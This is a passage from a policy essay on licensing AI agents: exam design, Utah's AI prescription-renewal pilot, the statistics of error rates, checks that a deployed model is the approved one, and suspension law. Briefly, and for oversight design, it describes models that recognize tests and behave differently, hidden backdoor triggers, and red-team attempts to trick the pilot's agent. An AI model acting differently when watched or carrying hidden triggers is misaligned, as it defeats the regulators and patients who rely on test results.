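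Sutherland's explanation applies less well to agents. An adviser's reputation follows them to the next job, whereas an agent's bad record mostly hurts the company that runs it. An agent also cannot resign from an insurer that cheats its customers, but it can refuse an instruction, and a regulator could require the insurer to record each refusal. A sudden rise in refusals might give the same kind of warning as a wave of advisers leaving a firm.

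An ethics section would therefore be worth including in an agent's exam, mainly to measure what the developer's training has achieved, since passing it wouldn't make the agent more honest.

### Do exam scores predict an agent's work?

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, compared what models know with how much they help people. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three AI models, and a control group used any source they liked.

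When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details, and they sometimes missed the right answer when the model offered it. Neither standard medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

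The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out an illness. Still, the study identifies a gap in written exams. An exam question normally contains all the facts the candidate needs, but an agent renewing a prescription or settling a claim has to get them from someone who may not know which ones matter.

Many existing tests don't require the model to apply what it knows. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean benchmarks, classified 61 percent of 7,340 questions as pure recall. Failures to apply knowledge made up 21 percent of the wrong answers on those questions and 44 percent on the questions that required the most application. The two sets required different knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of application. Still, a licensing exam made from such questions would test whether an agent knew the rules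 on burst pipes much more than whether it could recognize a burst pipe from a plumber's report.

Consistency is another problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86 percent. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) similarly describes a small model that answers a math problem correctly but gives quite different answers when the wording changes.

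For an insurer, this could mean that two neighbors with the same leak get different decisions because they described it differently. An exam for agents should therefore ask each question several times in different words. This would be pointless with a human candidate, who would remember the earlier answer, but it is easy to do with software. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in the experiment by Kelly and colleagues, so the exam for an agent that judges photographs of damage should include many such photographs.

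The exam may also contain mistakes. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that twelve models all missed the same 107 medical questions. One refers to a missing figure. In another, all the models gave the same answer, which differs from the official one, and in a third, the option marked correct is garbled. No clinicians have independently judged the disputed answers, so some of the 107 may be sound but difficult. But if even 1 percent of an exam's official answers were wrong, the exam couldn't show whether an agent made serious errors in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

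Human examiners are fallible too. According to *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail results in a British clinical exam for doctors. If a board uses people to grade an agent's conversations, at least two of them should grade each conversation independently.

### Agents that recognize a test

Most people drive more carefully during a driving test. The examiner can accept this because the test at least shows that the candidate knows how to drive carefully. An agent that behaves well only during tests is more worrying because it could handle thousands of real cases the day after it passes.

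*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models could tell tests from real use. Models were asked to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into evaluations and actual deployments. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group. Models were better at spotting tests in which they acted as agents than tests in the form of ordinary chats, which is a problem for designing a license for agents.

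A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently in it. The experiment with o3 is stronger evidence that awareness of being tested affects behavior, because the researchers changed how aware the model was and saw its behavior change too. But they were looking for deception, and the same effect may not apply to adding up a claim correctly.

A regulator can make a test harder for the agent to recognize by using real past claims, with the names changed, instead of tidy invented ones. It could also have people pose as customers while the agent is in supervised practice, without marking their cases in any way the agent can see. These measures would work less well against the kind of hidden trigger that Betley, Tan and colleagues trained into a model, because the tester would have to find the trigger by chance.

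Supervised practice has an advantage here because the customers are real and the agent may be unable to tell which of its decisions someone will review. Utah's prescription pilot is the best-documented attempt at supervised practice so far.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. A patient confirms their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses, and decides whether to renew. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It passes complicated cases to a physician, and a patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

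Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing laws against Doctronic for twelve months, but it did not license the company's agent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although its title calls it a draft, both sides signed it in October 2025. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Bressman told the Associated Press the state had still given a medical license to something that isn't human, "whether or not we want to call it that".

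In Doctronic's Utah pilot, physicians gradually review less of the agent's work. Another company, Legion, has a similar Utah pilot for psychiatric drugs with nearly the same phases, but the Utah Department of Commerce lists numerical pass marks for Legion's pilot. The Doctronic agreement specifies what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no minimum.

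| Phase | Cases | Physician's review | Agreement required of Doctronic | Agreement required of Legion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every case, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | No figure | Over 98% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards | No figure | Over 99% |
| 3 | All later cases | A monthly sample, which is 5–10% for Doctronic | No figure | No figure published |

The agreement counts Doctronic's cases by patient, while Legion's are counted by request. News reports describe Doctronic's phases differently. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean 2,250 reviews across the nine classes the agreement lists. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10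 percent of cases in phase two. If that applied to the 1,000 patients in the agreement, physicians would check about 100 of them. A state relying on a trial period should publish one version of these numbers, because they determine how much the trial can show.

#### What the company had shown beforehand

Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits. The agent's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of them, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2 percent. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. The study also tested the agent on diagnosing new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner.

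Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, says that the evidence from before the launch was limited and that in March there were no plans for an independent evaluation.

*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) criticized the pilot more broadly in April. Bressman wrote that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can do very well on test questions and still make things up, flatter patients or behave unpredictably. He wants national standards that measure those risks before an agent treats anyone. He argued that companies in Utah choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and deploy their agents with a promise to study the results later.

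Bressman is right about the benchmarks, at least in Doctronic's case. His complaint about deploying first is weaker for phase one, when a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. This gives patients roughly the same protection as a resident's patients have. The complaint would be much stronger in phase two, when a patient may take the drug before anyone reviews the decision.

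Utah's medical board wanted the pilot stopped. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter objecting that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State officials refused to suspend the pilot, saying that physicians were still reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). The board voted unanimously in May to adopt the letter and asked for a joint meeting on how to regulate such pilots (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

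#### The first results

Utah published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. After a second physician reviewed those cases, 97 percent of all recommended renewals had approval from at least one physician. Physicians thought 31 percent of the cases the agent passed to them didn't need a physician.

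Out of 100 requests, then, the first reviewer would question about six or seven renewals and find about nine referrals unnecessary. An unnecessary referral takes some of the patient's time, while a wrong renewal could cause bleeding or a dangerous drug interaction. A license should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of disagreement, because a single agreement rate could improve while dangerous renewals became more common. Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce unnecessary referrals, but it might also approve some renewals that needed a closer look.

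About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the possible harm in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, though the state thinks they are unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office wrote that it was too early for firm conclusions.

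The results warrant caution because the sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered. A reviewer can notice that the agent forgot to ask about kidney disease, but not that a patient has it and didn't mention it. The medical board's chair raised this problem at the May meeting. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot, and the state later listed improved requirements for those records among its changes to the pilot.

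Doctronic's 91 percent would fall well short of Legion's 98 percent pass mark, and the 97 percent that counts either physician's approval would also miss it. The agent may still be no worse than a doctor. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful physicians agree only about nine times in ten, an agent could reach 98 percent only if its reviewers tended to approve whatever it suggested. A better test would have physicians decide each case before seeing the agent's answer, then compare their disagreements with the agent to their disagreements with each other.

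The same slides report that an independent evaluation has begun and that Utah has removed one drug from the list. They also mention a state-monitored "digital residency" as a possible route to a physician's license for AI. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. The state has also approved other pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots from Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

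### How many cases are enough?

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The agent may be extremely safe, or it may make a serious error once in 200 cases and have been lucky. Statistics can put an upper limit on how high the error rate could plausibly be, given that result.

If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/*n* for small error rates. If the true rate were higher, the agent would make no serious errors in *n* cases less than 5 percent of the time.

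| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 | Phase one in Utah |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 | Phases one and two together |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | A possible standard for a license |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | A stricter standard |

Even if the agent made no serious errors in Utah's first two phases, its true rate could still be one serious error in every 417 renewals. At 100,000 renewals a month, that would be about 240 a month. In phase three, physicians would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals, so the total number of reviewed cases would reach 3,000 only after another 17,500 to 35,000 renewals.

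A single serious error makes the test longer. The agent would then need about 4,750 cases to show a serious error rate below 1 in 1,000, or about 6,300 if it made two errors. A rule that failed any agent with an error in 3,000 cases would also reject many good ones. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 percent chance of passing.

Companies whose agents fail might try again. An agent that averages one serious error per 1,000 cases has a 5 percent chance of passing the 3,000-case test. If it could take the test ten times, with fresh cases each time, its chance of passing at least once would be 40 percent. The regulator should therefore require companies to report every attempt, including those they abandon.

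The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Rewording 100 cases thirty times each doesn't produce 3,000 independent cases, although it is a good test of consistency. An average can also hide errors concentrated in a few drugs. Doctronic's list has 192 drugs, so 3,000 renewals spread evenly would include about 16 for each. Even with no errors in those 16, the upper bound on the error rate for any one drug would be about 17 percent. A regulator could reasonably require more cases for blood thinners than for vitamin D.

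Updates make testing much more expensive. If the developer changes the agent every month and each change needs a full retest, the agent needs 36,000 clean cases a year. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a physician. If reviewing a case cost the same, one test would cost $117,000 and a year of monthly tests about $1.4 million. A large company could afford that, but a rural clinic that handled 20 renewals a day would need 150 working days to collect 3,000 cases, so in July it would still be testing the January version.

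A full retest after every update is therefore unrealistic for most operators, even if the state requires one only for material changes. A cheaper method is to keep the 3,000 cases from the original test and run each new version on them. If the new version makes the same decision as the old one in 2,940 cases, physicians need to examine only the 60 that differ. The regulator should keep some of the cases secret and replace them regularly, so that the developer can't train the agent to pass.

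Recorded cases can't fully test an agent that talks to people. If a new version asks a question the old one never asked, the record contains no answer. If it stops asking about kidney disease, the patient's old answer may still be in the file, and the new version could appear safe because the old one asked the right question. After an update that changes how it questions patients, the agent would need at least a short return to supervised practice.

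## Checking that the licensed version is the one running

Test results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. Once licensed, the agent runs in a data center that the regulator may never visit, and the operator or the developer could replace part of the agent without telling anyone. Gambling regulators have a similar problem with slot machines, because a casino could replace the approved software with a version that pays out less.

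### File fingerprints

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a modern algorithm, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

GLI's *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023) describes how regulators use hashes to check gambling software. GLI, a private laboratory that tests gambling equipment, issues a hash for the software it certifies. An inspector on the casino floor calculates the hash of the software inside a machine and checks that the two match. GLI admits that this is slow when there are many machines. The Nevada Gaming Control Board publishes a program, *Hash Verifier*, that lets a casino look up whether the state has approved a particular piece of software.

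Kansas has automated the check. Under KRGC's *Central computer system; software validation* (2025), a state gambling regulation, a central computer checks each machine when it joins the system, and a machine that fails can't take bets until someone intervenes. A machine could be rigged to store the correct answer and repeat it, so the central computer must hold either a full copy of the software or a table of answers calculated from random starting values. It replaces the table daily so that a stored answer won't work the next day.

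Online gambling software is closer to an AI agent because it runs on the company's own servers. In a draft standard, GLI (2026) asks for the source code and checks that it compiles into exactly the program the company submitted. The company must also disclose the configuration it will use with real players. Auditors return every year if the regulator requires it.

An insurer could hash its claims agent's prompt, tool definitions and policy documents and file the results with the state. It couldn't hash the model's weights, which are on the developer's servers. Correcting a spelling mistake changes a file's hash as completely as rewriting the rules on evidence, so the hash doesn't show how much the file has changed. The insurer would have to file a new hash with a description of each change, and the license would determine which changes needed approval. A matching hash shows that the insurer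 has the approved prompt on file, but not that the agent used that prompt on yesterday's calls.

### Comparing outputs with a reference copy

Someone who can't inspect the files can still compare the agent's answers with those of a trusted copy. The comparison needs many answers because a language model's output is partly random, so one different answer proves little.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. They sent the same prompts repeatedly to commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and to copies running the weights that Meta had published. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they counted the positions where both had the same token (a word or part of one). The test statistic is:

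*D* = (average matches between two reference answers) + (average matches between two service answers) − 2 × (average matches between a reference answer and a service answer)

If the service runs the reference model, *D* should be close to zero. For example, if answers from the same source share 12 tokens on average and answers from different sources share 9, *D* is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The researchers then estimated how often chance would produce a value that large. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by one company, and 11 differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

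A difference in outputs doesn't prove that a company swapped the model. The company may have rounded the weights to save memory (quantization) or added a hidden watermark to the text. *DiFR* (2025) found that outputs from three of four companies serving a small Llama model diverged noticeably from the reference, but noted that harmless formatting differences can also cause this.

Three later studies looked for substituted or changed models on a larger scale or in a less reputable market:

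- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes. Two companies they asked about earlier suspected changes declined to give details, and two didn't reply.
- Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needed only the text of the answers. They looked for prompts on which a model was almost evenly split between two first tokens, because even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. One of the eight changes they found matches a public notice from the company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.
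- Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models at a discount or in countries the developers don't serve. They compared the resellers' answers with a library of answers from known models. Some endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled a small open model, GLM-4-9B.

| Study | Endpoints | Compared with | Share that differed |
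|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31, from nine companies | Meta's published weights | 11 (35%) |
| Chauvin and colleagues, hourly checks | 189, from ten companies | The same endpoint earlier | 29 (15%) |
| Chauvin and colleagues, daily checks for 23 days | 53 | The same endpoint earlier | 8 (15%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24, from three resellers | Answers from known models | 11 (46%) matched the wrong model; 3 more deviated substantially |

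The resellers' rate is weak evidence of the risk to an insurer that buys directly from a developer, since the hourly checks found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. But the resellers' results show how much harm a substitution could cause. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, and about 37 percent through the resellers.

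#### How far to trust a failed test

Zhang and colleagues also tried their methods on endpoints they had set up themselves, so they knew which model each one was running. The library method wrongly flagged 3 percent of endpoints running the claimed model and missed 5 percent of substitutions. The test from *Model Equality Testing* missed 19 percent of substitutions.

Those error rates can still produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 20 of a state's 1,000 licensed agents were running the wrong model, the library method would catch 19 of them and also flag about 29 agents running the right model. A failed test is therefore a good reason to inspect an operator's records, but weak grounds for punishing anyone.

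Simpler methods do worse. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish full models from quantized versions by their writing, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model its name is also unreliable, because a system prompt can change its answer.

A company could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that uses 200 ordinary-looking requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. The test scores how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it, adjusts for settings that affect all the answers, and counts those that remain very surprising. It wrongly flagged services running the promised model at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a substitute answered 10 percent of requests, the test caught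 it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 experiments, while two older tests never caught it in the experiments that included them. But at the same 10 percent rate, the new test never caught the substitute in one experiment where it was the previous release of the same model, a switch that a regulator would particularly want to catch.

The test also requires the promised model's weights, which a regulator won't have if the agent uses a closed model. The regulator could instead save several thousand answers when it approves the agent and compare later answers with them. This could reveal a change but not its cause, which might be a new model, an edited prompt or different hardware.

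### Hardware that attests to what it runs

Some processors can provide more direct evidence through remote attestation. They have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the company running the server can't read or alter. When software starts there, the processor calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A regulator anywhere can check the signature and compare the hash with the approved one. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), remote attestation now covers the graphics processors that run large models as well as the main processor.

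*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system that extends the check to the model. The attested software contains the expected hashes of the weights and configuration files, and it loads only files that match. A developer could use this to prove which weights it was running without showing them to anyone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the slowdown is under 7 percent for a small Llama model and almost zero for a larger one.

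Attestation shows what the system was running when it started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as reliable as the chip's design, the regulator's list of approved hashes and the manufacturer's honesty. Text that another server adds to the prompt later isn't part of the hash, so attestation might have missed the old instructions that led Grok to produce antisemitic output. An operator could also keep one attested server for inspectors and send customers to another. Preventing this would require the attested machine to sign the record of each call.

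None of this works unless the developer offers attestation, which a small clinic has little power to demand.

### Version records and replay

A patient may complain in March about a prescription from the previous June, when the agent had a different prompt and perhaps a different model. The ALEC draft therefore requires a "Clinical Logic Snapshot", an unalterable record of every version the company deploys, including its weights, decision logic and prompts. The company must keep each snapshot for two years so that state auditors can "replay" the logic behind a particular patient's treatment.

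The requirement doesn't apply to parts the company can't access, and the draft gives general-purpose language models from other companies as an example. For many agents, the snapshot would therefore leave out the part that does most of the reasoning. It could still help to establish several things:

- **Which instructions were in force.** An auditor could see whether the prompt told the agent to prefer the company's own pharmacy.
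- **Whether the ordinary software worked.** If a separate program blocks doses above a limit, the auditor can run it again and get exactly the same result.
- **What the agent did with the model's answer.** If the company also saved that answer, the auditor could discover that the model had recommended a physician but the software had renewed the prescription anyway.

Without the model, replay can't show why it gave that answer or whether it usually would. This weakens another clause in the draft, under which the state may presume unlawful steering if a company's AI recommends an affiliated business unusually often. The company can use its snapshots to show that objective data drove the preference. But a model can favor a pharmacy without being told to, and a neutral prompt wouldn't rule that out. If the developer still offered the same version, a better test would be to swap the pharmacies'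 names in past cases and see whether the recommendations changed.

Even an auditor who has the model may not reproduce the original answer in one replay. Chauvin and colleagues note that a model's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because of other requests the server is handling. The auditor should therefore run the case many times. If the agent renewed the prescription in 97 of 100 runs, the original renewal was probably typical of that version.

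The snapshot clause has some gaps that a legislature could easily fix. It doesn't require the company to save the model's input and output text or the name of the model version. It doesn't specify when the two years begin, so a company might argue that it could delete the snapshot of a version still in use. Two years may also be too short. The draft requires malpractice coverage to continue for the state's full limitation period plus a year after a company closes, which suggests that claims could arrive after the snapshots are gone. The company also keeps its own snapshots. If it had to send the state a hash of each one on the day it deployed that version, it couldn't later change the snapshot without detection.

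### Test cases without warning

After an agent is licensed, people posing as customers could keep testing it through the ordinary phone line or website. They should use new test cases each time. Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could recognize familiar test questions and send only those to the model it had promised.

For a claims agent, the invented customers would need policies in the insurer's database, so someone at the insurer would have to help. That person should be a compliance officer who doesn't report to the team running the agent.

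A small test may not show whether the running agent is the approved one. Suppose the approved agent wrongly denies 2 percent of valid claims and the running agent wrongly denies 6 percent. In a test of 50 valid claims, the approved agent would wrongly deny one on average and the running agent three. But the approved agent would wrongly deny three or more in about 8 percent of such tests by chance. With 200 claims, the averages are 4 and 12, and the approved agent would reach 12 in fewer than one in 1,000 tests.

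### Has the agent changed, or have the cases?

Suppose nobody changes the agent, but a hurricane hits and half of the insurer's 1,000 monthly claims are now for storm damage. The agent still wrongly denies 2 percent of ordinary claims, but it wrongly denies 10 percent of storm claims. That makes 10 plus 50 wrongful denials, or 6 percent overall, the same rate a bad prompt edit might cause.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) distinguishes a silent update by the model's provider from a shift in the incoming cases. It warns that a monitor that only counts errors will catch neither, and recommends tracking such things as the length of answers and their similarity to earlier ones. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends continually rerunning a fixed set of test prompts. Together, the fixed cases and a record of what customers are claiming for can usually separate the causes:

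| Cause | Results on the fixed cases | Incoming claims | Hashes of the insurer's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer edits the prompt | Change | Same mix as before | Change |
| The developer replaces the model | Change | Same mix as before | Stay the same |
| A hurricane hits | Stay the same | Far more storm damage | Stay the same |

If the developer replaced the model in the same week as the hurricane, both kinds of evidence would change. The insurer could then find out how much of the decline came from the weather by running the approved version on the new storm claims, if the developer still offered that version.

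Some undeclared changes are accidents, as xAI says Grok's was. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded its Claude models' answers. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An operator using that model would have had nothing to declare, though rerunning the same test cases every day might have alerted it to the problem.

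Under the ALEC draft, the state can suspend a license over declining performance whatever the cause. That makes sense for protecting patients, but the cause should affect any further penalty, because an insurer is to blame for hiding a prompt edit but not for a hurricane. The draft's yearly performance reports could also come too late. If the insurer made its prompt edit just after one report, and wrongful denials rose from 20 to 60 a month, 480 more customers would lose valid claims before the next report. Monthly reports would add little work, because the operator should be running the fixed cases anyway.

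## Suspending and revoking a license

An operator can switch off a dangerous agent in seconds, but a state may need months to revoke its license, because American law gives license holders the right to contest the decision. The state can temporarily suspend the license to stop the harm quickly, then decide whether to revoke it.

### From complaint to reinstatement

Suppose a state has enacted the ALEC draft, and a pharmacist there complains that a licensed agent renewed blood thinners for three patients soon after they had serious bleeding. The company may already have known about this. The draft requires it to report serious harm to patients, material near misses, and malfunctions that affect clinical output, but sets no deadline.

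Complaints could also come from other agents, such as one that checks prescriptions for the pharmacy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting agents file incident reports, but warns that attackers could use false reports to distract a regulator from real incidents. A competitor could also file false reports to get a rival suspended, so the state should require an identifiable person or company behind every report.

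The director of the state's licensing division can then demand records, audit the company, and subpoena documents and testimony. Meanwhile the agent may be renewing thousands more prescriptions, so the director has to decide whether to suspend the license before holding a hearing.

The most useful precedent is a horse racing case. In June 1976, a horse named Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York, and a urine test found a drug in its system. The state suspended trainer John Barchi's license for 15 days without a formal hearing. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie detector tests supported his claim that he knew nothing about the drug. But New York's rules presumed that the trainer had either drugged the horse or carelessly let someone else do it, unless he could show otherwise.

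In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed New York's 15-day suspension of a horse trainer's license after a drug test on his horse. The Court held that the trainer, Barchi, had a property interest in his license, so the Due Process Clause protected it. The state could suspend him before a hearing if it had probable cause to believe that the horse had been drugged and that he had been at least negligent. The testing official's word was enough at that stage. But the state then had to provide a prompt hearing, and New York's statute didn't guarantee one. It set no deadline for the hearing and gave the racing board up to 30 days afterwards to decide, so a trainer could serve the full suspension before learning whether it was justified. The Court therefore found Barchi's suspension unconstitutional.

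The U.S. Supreme Court has treated drivers similarly. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), it let Illinois suspend or revoke the licenses of repeat traffic offenders based on official records, with a full hearing only afterwards. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), it let Massachusetts suspend a driver's license based on a police officer's report, because the driver could get a prompt hearing.

These cases suggest that the director could suspend the prescribing agent's license based on the three patients' records and a physician's opinion. The hearing should follow within days, since a startup with no other product might not survive a month without revenue. The ALEC draft doesn't specify whether a suspension can take effect before a hearing or how soon the hearing must follow, leaving both to the state's general law on administrative procedure.

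#### A chance to fix the problem

Federal agencies must usually warn a license holder before they start proceedings to suspend or revoke the license. Section 558(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* requires the agency to tell the holder in writing what conduct may justify the action, and to give the holder a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the violation was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. The rule would bind a federal office like the one Bergman proposes. States have their own procedure acts, many with a similar rule.

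ATF's *§ 555.71 Opportunity for compliance*, which covers businesses that handle explosives, gives the license holder 15 days to respond to a warning. A surgeon with poor judgment could improve little in that time, but an AI company could restore an old prompt in an afternoon and announce that it now complied. If regulators always accepted such a fix, a careless company could keep its license indefinitely by fixing only the faults they noticed.

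The exceptions would cover the blood thinner case, because it endangers patients, and the case of an operator that deliberately hid a prompt edit. They apply less clearly to a claims agent that accidentally denies valid claims. A legislature could let a successful repair end a suspension but still count the violation toward revocation if the agent commits more violations.

#### The hearing, the order and the way back

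Under the ALEC draft, any disciplinary action is a "contested case", a formal proceeding that the company can ask a court to review. The director must support the decision with written findings and substantial evidence. The possible penalties are a reprimand, probation, a restricted license, suspension, revocation and fines. A restricted license suits software well, because the company can, within minutes, stop its agent from renewing blood thinners while still letting it renew vitamin D.

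The draft doesn't say how a company gets its license back. If the fault was technical, the state could test the repaired agent on cases like those that went wrong and then return it to supervised practice. The state would have little reason to make the company wait years, as it might with a dishonest doctor, unless the company's managers had hidden the fault.

A pending renewal could also keep a faulty agent working. The last sentence of FindLaw's *5 U.S.C. § 558* provides that a federal license for a continuing activity does not expire while a timely renewal application is pending. If an agent's one-year license term ended and the agency took six months to review its new test results, the agent could keep working for those six months unless the agency suspended the license.

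### Whose interest is at stake

Barchi's case fits AI agents well. The drug was in the horse, but the trainer held the license, so he had the property interest and the right to a hearing. Similarly, if a company holds the license for its agent, the company has the property interest and can contest a suspension. The ALEC draft requires the company to name a compliance official, who can receive legal papers and notices on its behalf.

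Bressman and his co-authors propose issuing the license in the agent's own name, which would make this harder. As Chan and colleagues note, AI agents are not legal entities, so the agent couldn't own the license or hire a lawyer to defend it. The developer could argue that revocation would destroy its product, and every hospital using the agent could argue that it would lose a service. If 30 hospitals used the agent, 31 parties might demand a hearing. A statute that licenses agents directly should name one party that receives the notice and may contest it, and let the others submit evidence.

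A state could also borrow New York's presumption. If a licensed agent caused certain kinds of harm, the law would presume the operator negligent unless the operator could show that it had tested and monitored the agent properly. Barchi complained that no trainer could guard a horse against everyone who might reach it by stealth. An operator could similarly object that it can't guard against a developer changing a model without warning. The Supreme Court accepted New York's presumption partly because state rules already required trainers to guard their horses, so a legislature should first give operators a clear duty to monitor their agents.

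### Making the order take effect

The simplest order would require the company to turn off its agent. Under the ALEC draft, a company that disobeyed could face a cease-and-desist order, a court injunction and daily fines. These threats would probably be enough to make a large insurer comply. They would work less well against a foreign company with no assets in the state, or someone running an agent on their own computer.

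The state could make an agent harder to use by withdrawing its credentials. Chan and colleagues propose digital certificates that contain claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. Web browsers check similar certificates to confirm who controls a website's domain. A pharmacy's computer could require a valid state certificate before accepting an agent's prescription. To stop the agent, the state would mark its certificate as revoked on a public status list.

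The pharmacy could check the list for every prescription, or the certificate could expire each day unless the state renewed it. After its license was revoked, an agent that handled 100,000 prescription renewals a month could complete at most about 3,300 more before a daily certificate expired, or about 140 before an hourly one did. But with hourly certificates, every licensed agent would have to stop if the state's computers failed for two hours. Daily certificates and a frequently updated list would be a reasonable compromise.

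Chan and colleagues leave several questions about certificates open:

- **When should someone revoke a certificate?** They point out that claims about an agent's future behavior can become outdated as it keeps operating. Automatic expiry would help, but the state should also revoke a certificate when the operator makes a material change without the required approval.
- **How can a pharmacy tell that the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with?** A revoked agent might borrow another agent's certificate. It might also hand the work to a second agent, so Chan and colleagues suggest identifiers that link such helpers to the agent that created them.
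- **What recourse should there be for mistakes?** A wrong entry on the status list could stop a sound agent everywhere at once, so the operator would need a quick way to correct it, as well as the prompt hearing that *Barry v. Barchi* requires.
- **Who should oversee the organizations that issue certificates?** Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. The websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't. The ALEC draft would let the director accept private accreditation as evidence that an agent meets its benchmarks, which carries the same risk.

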